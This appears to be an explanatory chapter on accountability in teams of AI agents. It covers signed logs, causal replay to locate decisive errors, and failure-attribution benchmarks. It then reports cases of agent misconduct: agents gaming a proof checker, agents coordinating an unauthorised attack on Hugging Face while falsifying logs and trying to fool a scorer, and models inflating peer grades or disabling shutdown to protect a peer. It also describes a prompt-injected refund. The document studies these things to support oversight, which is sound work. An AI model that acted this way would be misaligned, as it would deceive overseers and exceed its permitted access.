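A fingerprint can confirm that a saved message is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost message from it. Alqithami advises operators to discard the raw data once the fingerprints are stored, to protect privacy. That would be a mistake for the billing team, because the engineer needs the orchestrator's actual message to understand the deletion. She could keep the originals for a fixed period and restrict who can read them. The record also has no field for the authority behind an action.

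A signed log entry can still be false, for example if the testing agent writes "all tests ran" when some did not. Test results in the log, like those in the owner's approval requests, should therefore come directly from the program that runs the tests.

### Replaying a run with one step corrected

Reading the log can suggest a cause, but the most visible step is often the wrong one to blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the most visible step because it moves the money, but the mistake was the decision just before it. To test whether a step caused the outcome, an investigator has to change that step and rerun everything after it.

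Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error in this way. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones adjust to the correction. The error is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

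If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

A single replay is not enough for language models, which may act differently each time. Canale and Soulis restore the situation before the chosen step, substitute a new action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, as a placebo. The effect of the new action is the difference between the two success rates:

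$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}}}{k}$$

$s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{original}}$ are the numbers of continuations that succeed after the new and original actions, and $k = 5$ is the number of continuations run for each. The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

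Suppose the owner asks a team how many customers the shop charged twice last month. The payment records show 14, but the research agent reports 41. The writing agent copies 41 into the report. The reviewing agent, which has instructions to check every figure against the payment records, passes it. The engineer restores the run at each agent's step and replays it ten times with that agent's action corrected:

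| Correction | Correct reports in 10 replays |
| :- | :- |
| None (placebo) | 1 |
| Research agent reports 14 | 9 |
| Writing agent marks 41 as unchecked | 1 |
| Reviewing agent checks the figure | 8 |

This example assumes, for simplicity, that the placebo gives the same result at all three steps. Correcting the research agent then adds 80 percentage points, and correcting the reviewing agent adds 70. Correcting the writing agent adds nothing, because the reviewing agent usually removes the mark and passes the figure anyway. Under the rule of blaming the earliest decisive error, the research agent is responsible. Ten replays are too few to show that correcting the research agent works better than correcting the reviewing agent, since the 95% intervals are roughly 60 to 98% and 49 to 94%.

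A replay tests only the correction that the engineer tried. The writing agent might have prevented the error by asking for the source of the figure, so the result does not prove that the agent was unable to prevent it. Small differences between corrections can also change the outcome. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent handled compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an inadequate email. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run rewrote the email, and four or five of the five continuations succeeded after each rewrite, compared with one for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, although three did when the original refund stayed in place.

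Replay also works only if the engineer can restore the situation the agents were in. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replay for 80 of 111 coding runs. The others printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens. Websites are harder to restore because they change and their owners control them. For browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to predict how the corrected run would have ended, which is weaker evidence than running it. The billing team's engineer should save a copy of the system before each important action and replay in a sandbox, so that the replays do not send customers repeated emails.

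### When two agents could each have prevented the failure

Made separately, the two successful corrections raise the success rate by 80 and 70 points. These gains total 150 points, although the rate could rise by only 90, because the failure needed both a wrong figure and a missed check, and removing either was usually enough to prevent it. Both agents therefore caused the failure in the ordinary sense that it would probably not have happened if either agent had not made its mistake.

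That test can fail when several agents make the same mistake. Suppose two research agents independently report 41, and the writing agent always uses the higher figure. Correcting one agent's figure doesn't change the result because the other still reports 41, so an investigator who corrected them one at a time would clear both.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal account of actual causation that handles such cases. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some permitted change to the other facts. Here, each research agent's mistake would have mattered if the other had reported 14. Hana Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define a degree of responsibility:

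$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is now the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own act decides the outcome. Each of the two research agents has a degree of 1/2, and each would have 1/3 if there were three of them. In the original case, the research agent and the reviewing agent each have a degree of 1, treating each correction as certain to work, because no other change is needed. These numbers are not shares of the blame, so they need not add up to 1.

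The Shapley value, which developers also use to assign credit in training, does produce shares. Suppose all ten replays succeed when the engineer corrects both agents. Correcting the research agent adds 80 points if done first and 20 if done second, for an average of 50. Correcting the reviewing agent adds 70 points if done first and 10 if done second, for an average of 40. The two averages add up to the full 90-point improvement. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to detect when the effects of different events overlap or reinforce one another.

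The log must include each agent's instructions, because no formula can establish what an agent was supposed to do. If the orchestrator had told the reviewing agent to correct only the spelling, the replays might have given the same numbers, but the orchestrator would have been at fault for not assigning the check to anyone. To prevent a repeat, the engineer should repair both the search that produced 41 and the check that missed it.

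### How well models can find the mistake

The failed runs that Canale and Soulis used have 66 steps on average, so trying one correction ten times at every step would take about 660 continuations per run, plus the placebos. To avoid running so many, developers would like a model to read the log and identify the mistake, or at least narrow down the steps where it could be.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step that decided it. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the runs came from teams that an algorithm had assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people had designed. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

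The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same job. It read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The averages below give equal weight to the two parts of the dataset, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- |
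| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent that caused the failure, but it was worse than chance at finding the step. Even the best method for finding the step was only slightly better than chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that accuracy in finding the agent is the less demanding measure, because a model can name the right agent at the wrong step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero.

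The methods were more useful for analysing many failures together. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve, but it would be a poor basis for blaming an agent for a particular failure.

Later methods found the right step much more often, though most of the gain came before 2026. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one agent turns the log into a graph of what each agent received, produced and passed on. A second agent starts from a suspect and works backwards through the graph. It moves the blame to an earlier agent only after confirming in the original log that the error came from there. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the right agent in 71.2% of the algorithm-assembled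 runs and the right step in 55.2%, the highest step accuracy reported for those runs by August.

Better models and better methods both contributed to the gain since the first tests. Opus 5 found the right step 46.4% of the time when it read the raw log all at once, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in the 2025 test without the correct answer. But in Bakish and colleagues' comparison, two methods from 2025, A2P and RAFFLES, reached 47.5% with GPT-4o and 51.6% with Claude Sonnet 4, respectively. The new record is only about four more correct runs out of 125 than RAFFLES achieved. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers were within three steps of the right one, but these runs have at most ten steps, so that range can cover most of a run.

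The Magentic-One runs are longer and remain difficult. The graph method found the right step in 17 of the 58, which only equalled the best earlier results. CHIEF, the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, did better at finding the agent, with 72.4% against 63.8%. So the best methods identify the wrong step about 70% of the time, even for a team that people designed carefully.

Finding out which agent made an error requires checking how each agent used the information it received, as well as where that information came from. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. The paper's method therefore checks selected handoffs for whether the receiving agent introduced an error,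 passed one on or repaired it. It located the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once. In the case of the 41 customers, it should class the writing agent's copying as passing on an error.

These scores measure agreement with labels that can themselves be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15 to 30% of their judgements before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably disagree about a label because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. A model can also score well by exploiting clues in a benchmark. In one set of runs that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined, always picking the last step that contained written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. The same audit found clues in Who&When Pro, a later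 benchmark that supplied some of the runs for *BLADE*.

A more basic problem is that many failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that handled airline and retail requests. A rule that always blamed the last step agreed with the labels 67 to 96% of the time. But replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. The billing team's failure to ask about the accountant's invoice format would be just as hard to trace to one step, because the coding agent could have asked at many points.

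*ReplayRCA* avoids the need for labels by scoring a diagnosis on whether it leads to a repair. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models 62 failures from a simulated online retailer and let each model replace one action in each failed run. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, though the differences between models were not statistically significant. There were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth at repairing runs, but would have ranked first if the researchers had scored agreement with the other models about which step was at fault. All the runs were by single agents, so the experiment does not show how well the models could divide responsibility for a failure among the agents in a team.

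One model, GPT-6 Luna, chose the same step only 74% of the time when asked twice about the same failures. The billing team's engineer should therefore ask for several diagnoses and replay the most common suggestions before blaming an agent. She also should not assume that a model good at diagnosing failed runs would be good at supervising runs in progress. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it knew a run had failed, but by only 30.6 when it watched the same runs unfold and had to decide whether to step in.

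### Tracing responsibility while agents are still working

Alqithami's Adaptive Accountability Framework is meant to trace responsibility early enough to limit the damage. It uses records of the agents' actions to detect a change in the group's behaviour, estimate which agents contributed to it and intervene.

The detector adds up evidence of a change over time. If $Z_t$ is a measurement at step $t$, $\mu_0$ its normal average and $\delta$ an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

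$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the coding agent normally deletes one check per job, the allowance is one and the threshold is five. If it starts deleting four per job, the total goes from 2 to 4 to 6, and the detector raises the alarm on the third job. If only one job were unusual, the total would fall back to zero. The framework also raises the threshold when alarms come more often than a target rate. This limits false alarms, but a team that misbehaved constantly could gradually make the detector less sensitive.

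The framework then builds a graph that links an earlier event to a later one if the first helps predict the second. An agent's responsibility for an event depends on the paths from its actions to that event, and each link reduces a path's weight by a fifth. If the coding agent's path to a refund failure has one link and the testing agent's has two, the paths' weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so the agents receive 56% and 44% of the responsibility. However, a link does not prove that the earlier event caused the later one. If the orchestrator told both agents to hurry, the testing agent's conduct might predict the coding agent's without influencing it. A replay could distinguish influence from mere prediction because it changes one agent's action directly.

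After an alarm, the framework lowers the rewards of the agents it considers most responsible. If that fails, it can install a small program that blocks forbidden actions or restrict communication between the agents. Alqithami derives an upper limit on the long-run share of steps with violations:

$$\eta^\star = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g_{\max}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $H$ is the number of steps a penalty lasts, $\lambda$ is the penalty per step and $g_{\max}$ is the most an adversary can gain per step. If $\alpha = 0.05$, $H = 25$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $g_{\max} = 1$, the limit is about 24%. If $\lambda$ is 0.08 instead, the total penalty of 2 still exceeds the gain, as the theorem requires, but the limit is 125%, which is no constraint at all. Alqithami claims in the summary that the limit is below 100% whenever the penalty from intervention exceeds the adversary's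 gain, but the formula does not support that.

Alqithami tested the framework in 87,480 simulated runs, mostly with 10 to 100 agents. The agents played one of two games, either sharing a limited resource or contributing to a common fund. The framework reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. In a standard version of the resource game with 50 agents, the violation rate fell from 0.754 to 0.626. These results are more modest than the claim in the earlier version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), that intervention prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations.

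Tracing worked better than prevention. When a tenth of the agents were adversaries, the agent ranked most responsible was an adversary in 97% of scored cases. Tracing also helped to direct the interventions, which did not reduce violations without it. Blocking forbidden actions accounted for nearly all the improvement, and lowering rewards alone had almost no effect, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough. A simple rule that blocked every forbidden action eliminated violations and left the agents better off.

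The simulated agents were much simpler than language models. Each chose only how much to request or contribute, so a program could define a violation as a number above or below a limit. The shop owner could not use such a limit to judge whether deleting a check was a sensible repair. Detecting the adversaries took a median of 71 steps, and the billing team might have finished the job by then. Alqithami also simulated the log as an ordinary list that agents could only add to, so the experiments did not test the signatures.

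## Whether agents check and report one another

A log can help the engineer find out on Monday what went wrong on Thursday, but another agent could have warned the owner on Thursday if it had noticed the problem and chosen to report it. The evidence on whether agents do this is recent and mixed. Within a few months in 2026, some agents protested against fellow agents who cheated, others joined an attack they knew was outside their task and alerted no one, and others gave false marks to protect the agent they were reviewing.

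### Cheating and protest in one group

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues in September 2026, describes what happened when Google DeepMind studied how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics. Google DeepMind had not planned to study cheating. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web, in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, give detailed accounts of the paper.

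The group consisted of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, a technology news site, they had the same weights and core instructions, but each had a persona with its own area of mathematics. They had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some of the conjectures were easy exercises and others were unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof it accepted. Their instructions told them to collaborate, forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt to cheat and give it no credit.

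The program that checked the proofs was weaker than the warning suggested. It looked for four forbidden commands and confirmed that the protected parts of the file were unchanged and that the file compiled. But it did not forbid defining new notation, which Lean allows, so an agent could leave the text of a conjecture unchanged and redefine its symbols to make it trivially true. The billing team's coding agent would be doing the same if it kept the rule "every test must pass" but redefined "pass" to include skipped tests.

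The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered the notation trick while trying to get round a different fault in the checker. Within 27 minutes, the system had accepted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

Of the 38 agents that responded to the flaw, 14 used it to cheat. Nine of them did so with little hesitation, and the other five, whom the researchers call converts, refused at first. The remaining 24 were whistleblowers, meaning that they refused to cheat and tried to expose or stop those who did. Another 62 agents never noticed the flaw and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

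The converts changed their minds partly because they saw false proofs enter the library without penalty. One concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The rules also put honest agents at a disadvantage. Each problem closed permanently once someone had submitted an accepted proof, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the problem to a colleague who had spent almost none. One convert tried to beat the cheats by doing better mathematics, but gave up after repeatedly losing problems this way.

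One whistleblower, Prover-beta, read the proofs in the library, realised they were false, told three colleagues and filed complaints demanding disqualifications. It then stopped work until somebody restored the integrity of the competition. Another, Prover-rho, reproduced the trick in a test file without submitting it, posted a public warning, reported the method to the organisers and left. By boycotting the competition, these agents avoided cheating themselves, but they also left the cheating agents with less competition.

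Some agents that cheated also reported the flaw. Clark describes two of these agents, prover-zeta and prover-iota, that sent the organisers technical suggestions for fixing it. Reports from agents that broke the rules could therefore be useful, and a team should not discard them because of who sent them.

None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to an address that nobody read during the run, although the agents believed it reached the organisers. The agents also could not remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. The paper calls for institutions that would let agents do such things. Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to read the complaints, confirm the flaw and stop the run.

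The trick spread through the library without any agent having to recommend it. The system published each accepted file automatically, and agents looking for proof techniques found the false proofs and copied the method. Prover-beta also found the evidence in the library, and it alerted other agents by direct message. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. That holds for prover-theta, which found the flaw by itself and could have carried on alone. But without the library, most of the other cheats would have had to find the flaw for themselves, which would probably have slowed them down.

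### How much one run can show

According to both news accounts, the division into cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs, so it was not a freak event. The percentages still describe one run, and it would be a mistake to expect about a quarter of the agents in any team to protest. The agents read one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent. If the decisions of $n$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as a smaller number of independent agents:

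$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, 100 agents provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The 95% interval around a rate of 24% would run from about 17% to 33% for 100 independent agents, but from about 7% to 56% for nine.

The agents may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to see who would exploit them. It was wrong about the organisers' intentions, but an agent that thinks its honesty is being tested has an extra reason to be honest.

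The run does show that agents can protest without being told to report colleagues, and that copies of one model can respond to the same temptation in opposite ways. Testing one copy of an agent therefore may not predict how the others will behave.

### The Hugging Face attack as a group effort

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved more agents and far less dissent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board they used. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

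The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, which means that many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, as in most of its evaluations. But the agents installed software through the same internal service, and one of them noticed that it could create folders there. Over the next seven hours, it concluded that its task was impossible and realised that other agents could read the folders' names. It then created a folder whose name was a request for help.

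Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In about five days, some 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the programs, but they believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. Much of their later cooperation was an attempt to fool that model. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scoring worked.

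An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent would own a file, others would ask before changing it, and any of them could call for a hold or a veto. When one file's owner disappeared, another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. In another case, an agent allowed 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19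 began publishing cryptographic keys so they could sign important messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The billing team's owner would want rules like these, which require named owners, approval for risky changes and verifiable identities. Here they made an unauthorised group more effective. Judging a team therefore requires knowing whose rules its agents enforce, as well as whether they hold one another to account.

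Some agents gave up their own chances of passing so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. This required experiments that could crash an agent's own system or make its task impossible to finish. A few agents tried to recruit others with little budget left to run them. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the results could save hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have agreed. METR saw no sign of agents free-riding on the others' discoveries. Since each agent had its own task to pass, this behaviour is hard to explain as a response to a shared score. It would fit OpenAI's suggestion that training in collaboration had carried over to settings where collaboration was not allowed.

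### Objections that never reached a person

By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. METR used a model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the labels closely.

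The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One decided the activity was malicious and took no part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

In a third case, an agent considered using someone else's email account to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (deceiving people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to have been the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. It was willing to break into the company's systems but objected to sending one of its customers a misleading email. So an agent's objection could change what another agent did, at least when that other agent had asked for an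 opinion.

No agent is known to have alerted a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six, or less than 0.5%, in which an agent considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anybody and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. One of these agents had found a private key in a log, and it asked the group there to contain the leak urgently, although that group had probably caused it.

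The real number could be higher, because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and a similar search for tampering missed at least one case that METR already knew about. The agents were also unusual. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and most of those that found the board had an impossible task and were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure describes agents that had stayed on the board for hours, so it is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do if invited to join.

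The agents also interfered with the record of their work. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, they made the log show a false result for a command, and later versions of the technique let them run a different command from the one in the log. METR found only small trials, aimed at the imagined scorer rather than at people, but a person who relied on the log would still have been misled. An agent that reports a colleague will often have to cite such a log as evidence, which is another reason to record commands where agents can't tamper with the process.

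Automatic monitoring worked slightly better than peer reporting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Axios does not make clear how well they understood the board at the time. A peer report that day might have told them more, or they might still have let the evaluation continue.

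### Reviews that protect a colleague

In both cases, agents discovered misconduct while doing something else. The shop owner instead asks her reviewing agent to assess another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, examined whether models would assess another agent honestly if a bad result could lead to that agent's shutdown.

The researchers tested eight models from six companies, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them sometimes protected another model without being asked. They did so by deliberately making errors in their answers, changing system settings to disable a shutdown, pretending to go along with their instructions, and copying the other model's weights to another location. Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer. The model had an ordinary task and learned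 about its relationship with the other model from documents it read while working.

According to Fortune, some models acting as critics graded a peer accurately when they thought people were watching, but altered the grades or secretly saved the peer's weights when they thought nobody was. This is a serious problem for testing reviewers, because honest grades from a model that recognises the test are weak evidence of what it will do in normal use.

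Suppose the owner tells the reviewing agent that she will replace the coding agent if it scores below 60 out of 100 this month. The coding agent's work deserves 50, but the reviewing agent gives it 65, so the owner doesn't get the warning she was relying on. Only the reviewing agent has departed from its instructions, so this isn't collusion. The coding agent may not know that it needed help, and a search for secret communication would find nothing because the two agents haven't exchanged a message.

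It is less clear why the models do this. "Peer-preservation" suggests loyalty among AI systems, but an independent replication casts doubt on that explanation, though it confirmed the basic effect in five of the models. The models were about as likely to protect a human employee from being fired as an agent from being shut down. They may have been reluctant to seriously harm any colleague, or they may have been following a familiar kind of story in which a decent person protects a colleague. The replication did support the claim that models protect a peer more when they have worked well with it before. In one family of open models, the effect was generally weaker in larger models, though it did not fall steadily with size.

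The remedy depends on why a reviewer protects another agent. If it protects only other AI systems, the owner could ask it to assess work without saying who or what produced it. If it is trying to prevent a harsh consequence, hiding the consequence is more likely to help. To test which explanation is right, the developer could prepare 60 pieces of work and have the reviewer mark each one in three separate sessions. In the first, a low mark would lead to another agent's shutdown. In the second, a human contractor would lose the job, and in the third, the mark would have no consequences. Higher marks in the first two sessions than in the third would suggest that the reviewer is trying to prevent harsh consequences, and higher marks in the first than in the second would suggest that it favours other agents.

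The experiments were artificial, and the behaviour appeared in only some of the trials, so they do not show how often a reviewer would inflate its marks at work. They do give the owner a reason to ask for facts where she can. If she asks whether the refund test ran and what the result was, she or the engineer can compare the answer with the test program's own output. A mark out of 100 is easier to inflate without detection because there is no such output to compare it with.

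### What differed and what mattered

The three cases differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why some agents protested and others did not.

| | DeepMind's mathematics group | Hugging Face attack | Peer-preservation experiments |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Communication between agents | board, messages and library provided by the organisers | board the agents built for themselves | none needed; the critic read about its peer in documents |
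| Way to reach people | a complaints address that nobody read | none that the agents noticed | the review itself |
| Instructions | collaborate, and do not cheat | use only the specified flaw | do an assigned task, such as marking a peer's work |
| Stakes | credit for whoever submits a proof first | passing a task that was often impossible | the peer's possible shutdown |
| Monitoring | automatic checker; nobody reading the complaints | an alert that did not stop the evaluation | critics sometimes thought people were watching |
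| Response to misconduct | 24 of 100 agents resisted | a few objections, no known report to a person | some critics concealed a peer's faults |

A complaints address may make agents more likely to report one another. DeepMind's agents had one and used it, while some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave the lack of one as a reason for not reporting. Nobody has compared the same group with and without an address, and an agent that thinks reporting is "not my task" might ignore it. But giving every agent an address is easy, so the owner need not wait for proof that it works.

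tbreak reports that Paglieri and colleagues contrast their open channels with cases in which agents coordinated through hidden ones and few dissented. The comparison is suggestive, but the board in the Hugging Face attack was hidden only from people. Every agent on it could read what the others were doing, and most of them joined in. Making conduct visible to other agents is evidently not enough to make them resist it.

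Competition may have mattered more. In DeepMind's group, each false proof took a problem away from the honest agents, so they stood to gain by exposing the cheats. The agents attacking Hugging Face expected that a way to fool the scorer would help them all. An agent that reported the others would have lost their help and gained nothing for its own task. The billing team is more like the Hugging Face group, because a skipped test raises everyone's score. DeepMind's whistleblowers therefore give the owner little reassurance, unless they would also have protested against cheating that benefited them.

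The contrast could also be explained by the different models. DeepMind used Gemini, while about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an OpenAI research model that was never meant for release. Instructions explain less of the contrast, because both groups had clear rules and broke them. Rules alone are therefore not enough, but they may still help, since neither case included a similar group without rules for comparison.

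Two other influences have better evidence, because researchers observed the same models under different conditions. Some critics graded honestly only when they believed people were watching, and models protected peers more when they had a history of working well with them. Both results come from experiments in which an agent faced possible shutdown, so they may not apply to a refund test.

DeepMind's set-up could help settle the other questions. Researchers could test four versions of it by including or removing the complaints address, and by either closing problems after the first accepted proof or leaving them open to everyone. They would need to run each version several times and compare whole runs instead of individual agents, because the agents in a run influence one another. If whistleblowing became rare when the problems stayed open, the protests probably had more to do with competition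 than with a general commitment to honesty.

### Why a checker should differ from the agent it checks

METR's investigation was also a case of agents checking agents. The transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens each, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol.

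The agent analysing the transcripts made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a large part of the data for a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR then asked a second agent to review the case. That agent suggested that the analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

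The second opinion did more harm than good, because it was so lenient that it made the first seem strict. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but could not rule it out. It thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. This does not prove that using the same model caused the leniency. Most of the transcripts came from the other OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have been just as lenient with a model from another company. Having models from several companies review the same transcripts, along with some transcripts that people had already judged, would help show which explanation is right.

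A second checker is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If the first checker misses a share $m_1$ of the faults, and the second misses a share $c$ of the faults that the first has missed, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1 \times c$$

Suppose each checker misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of faults get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% get past both. For 500 faults, that is 60 undetected instead of 20. The second checker still misses only 20% of faults overall, because it misses just 10% of those the first caught, but catching those again doesn't reduce the number that get past both.

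The owner may therefore do better with a less accurate second checker that makes different mistakes from the first. If it misses 30% of faults, independently of the first, the two together let through only 6%. Choosing the second checker by its overall accuracy would let more faults through.

To measure $c$, the developer can plant faults and look only at those the first checker misses. If the first checker misses 20 out of 100, and the second misses 12 of those 20, the estimate of $c$ is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The developer would need several hundred planted faults to compare two candidates with any confidence.

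Different checkers also block more sound changes than similar ones do. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, and either can block a release. If they always make the same mistakes, they block 5% of sound changes, but if their mistakes are independent, they block 9.75%. The extra rejections are probably acceptable for changes to refunds, but not for changes to the wording of a help page.

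A checker that runs on a different model can still miss a problem if it relies on the same evidence. A reviewing agent on another company's model would have been just as likely to approve the skipped refund test if it saw only the statement "all tests pass". DeepMind's converts were falsely confident because the official checker had accepted their colleagues' proofs, while prover-beta discovered the problem by reading the proofs themselves. The billing team's reviewing agent should run the refund test on its own copy of the program instead of relying on the testing agent's report.

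Using a different model as the checker may not prevent protective reviews either, because all eight models in the peer-preservation study sometimes shielded a peer. The checker's working relationship with the agent may matter as much as which model the checker is. The developer could use a checker that has not worked with the coding agent and does not know what will happen to that agent after a bad review. The owner would decide what to do about the result without telling the checker in advance.

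## Making honest checking pay

A reviewing agent that can recognise a faulty change may still approve it if approval earns more reward. Suppose the billing team's developers give the agent 10 points in training for each change it approves and nothing for each one it rejects. An engineer audits some of the approved changes and deducts 60 points whenever she finds a serious fault.

### How much auditing is enough

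If the agent knows that a change is faulty, approving it still pays on average when

$$b > aP$$

where $b$ is the reward for approval, $a$ is the chance of an audit and $P$ is the penalty. If the engineer audits 10% of approved changes, the average penalty is 6 points, so approving a faulty change still earns 4. If she audits 20%, the average penalty is 12 and approval loses 2. The break-even rate is one in six, or about 17%.

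This assumes that audits always find the fault. If they find it only half the time, the break-even rate doubles to 33%. The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps its 10 points when the engineer catches it. If it loses them as well, and audits always find the fault, the rate falls to one in seven, or about 14%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses this stricter version for a language model that proposes actions, and also counts the effort of preparing an honest or a misleading justification.

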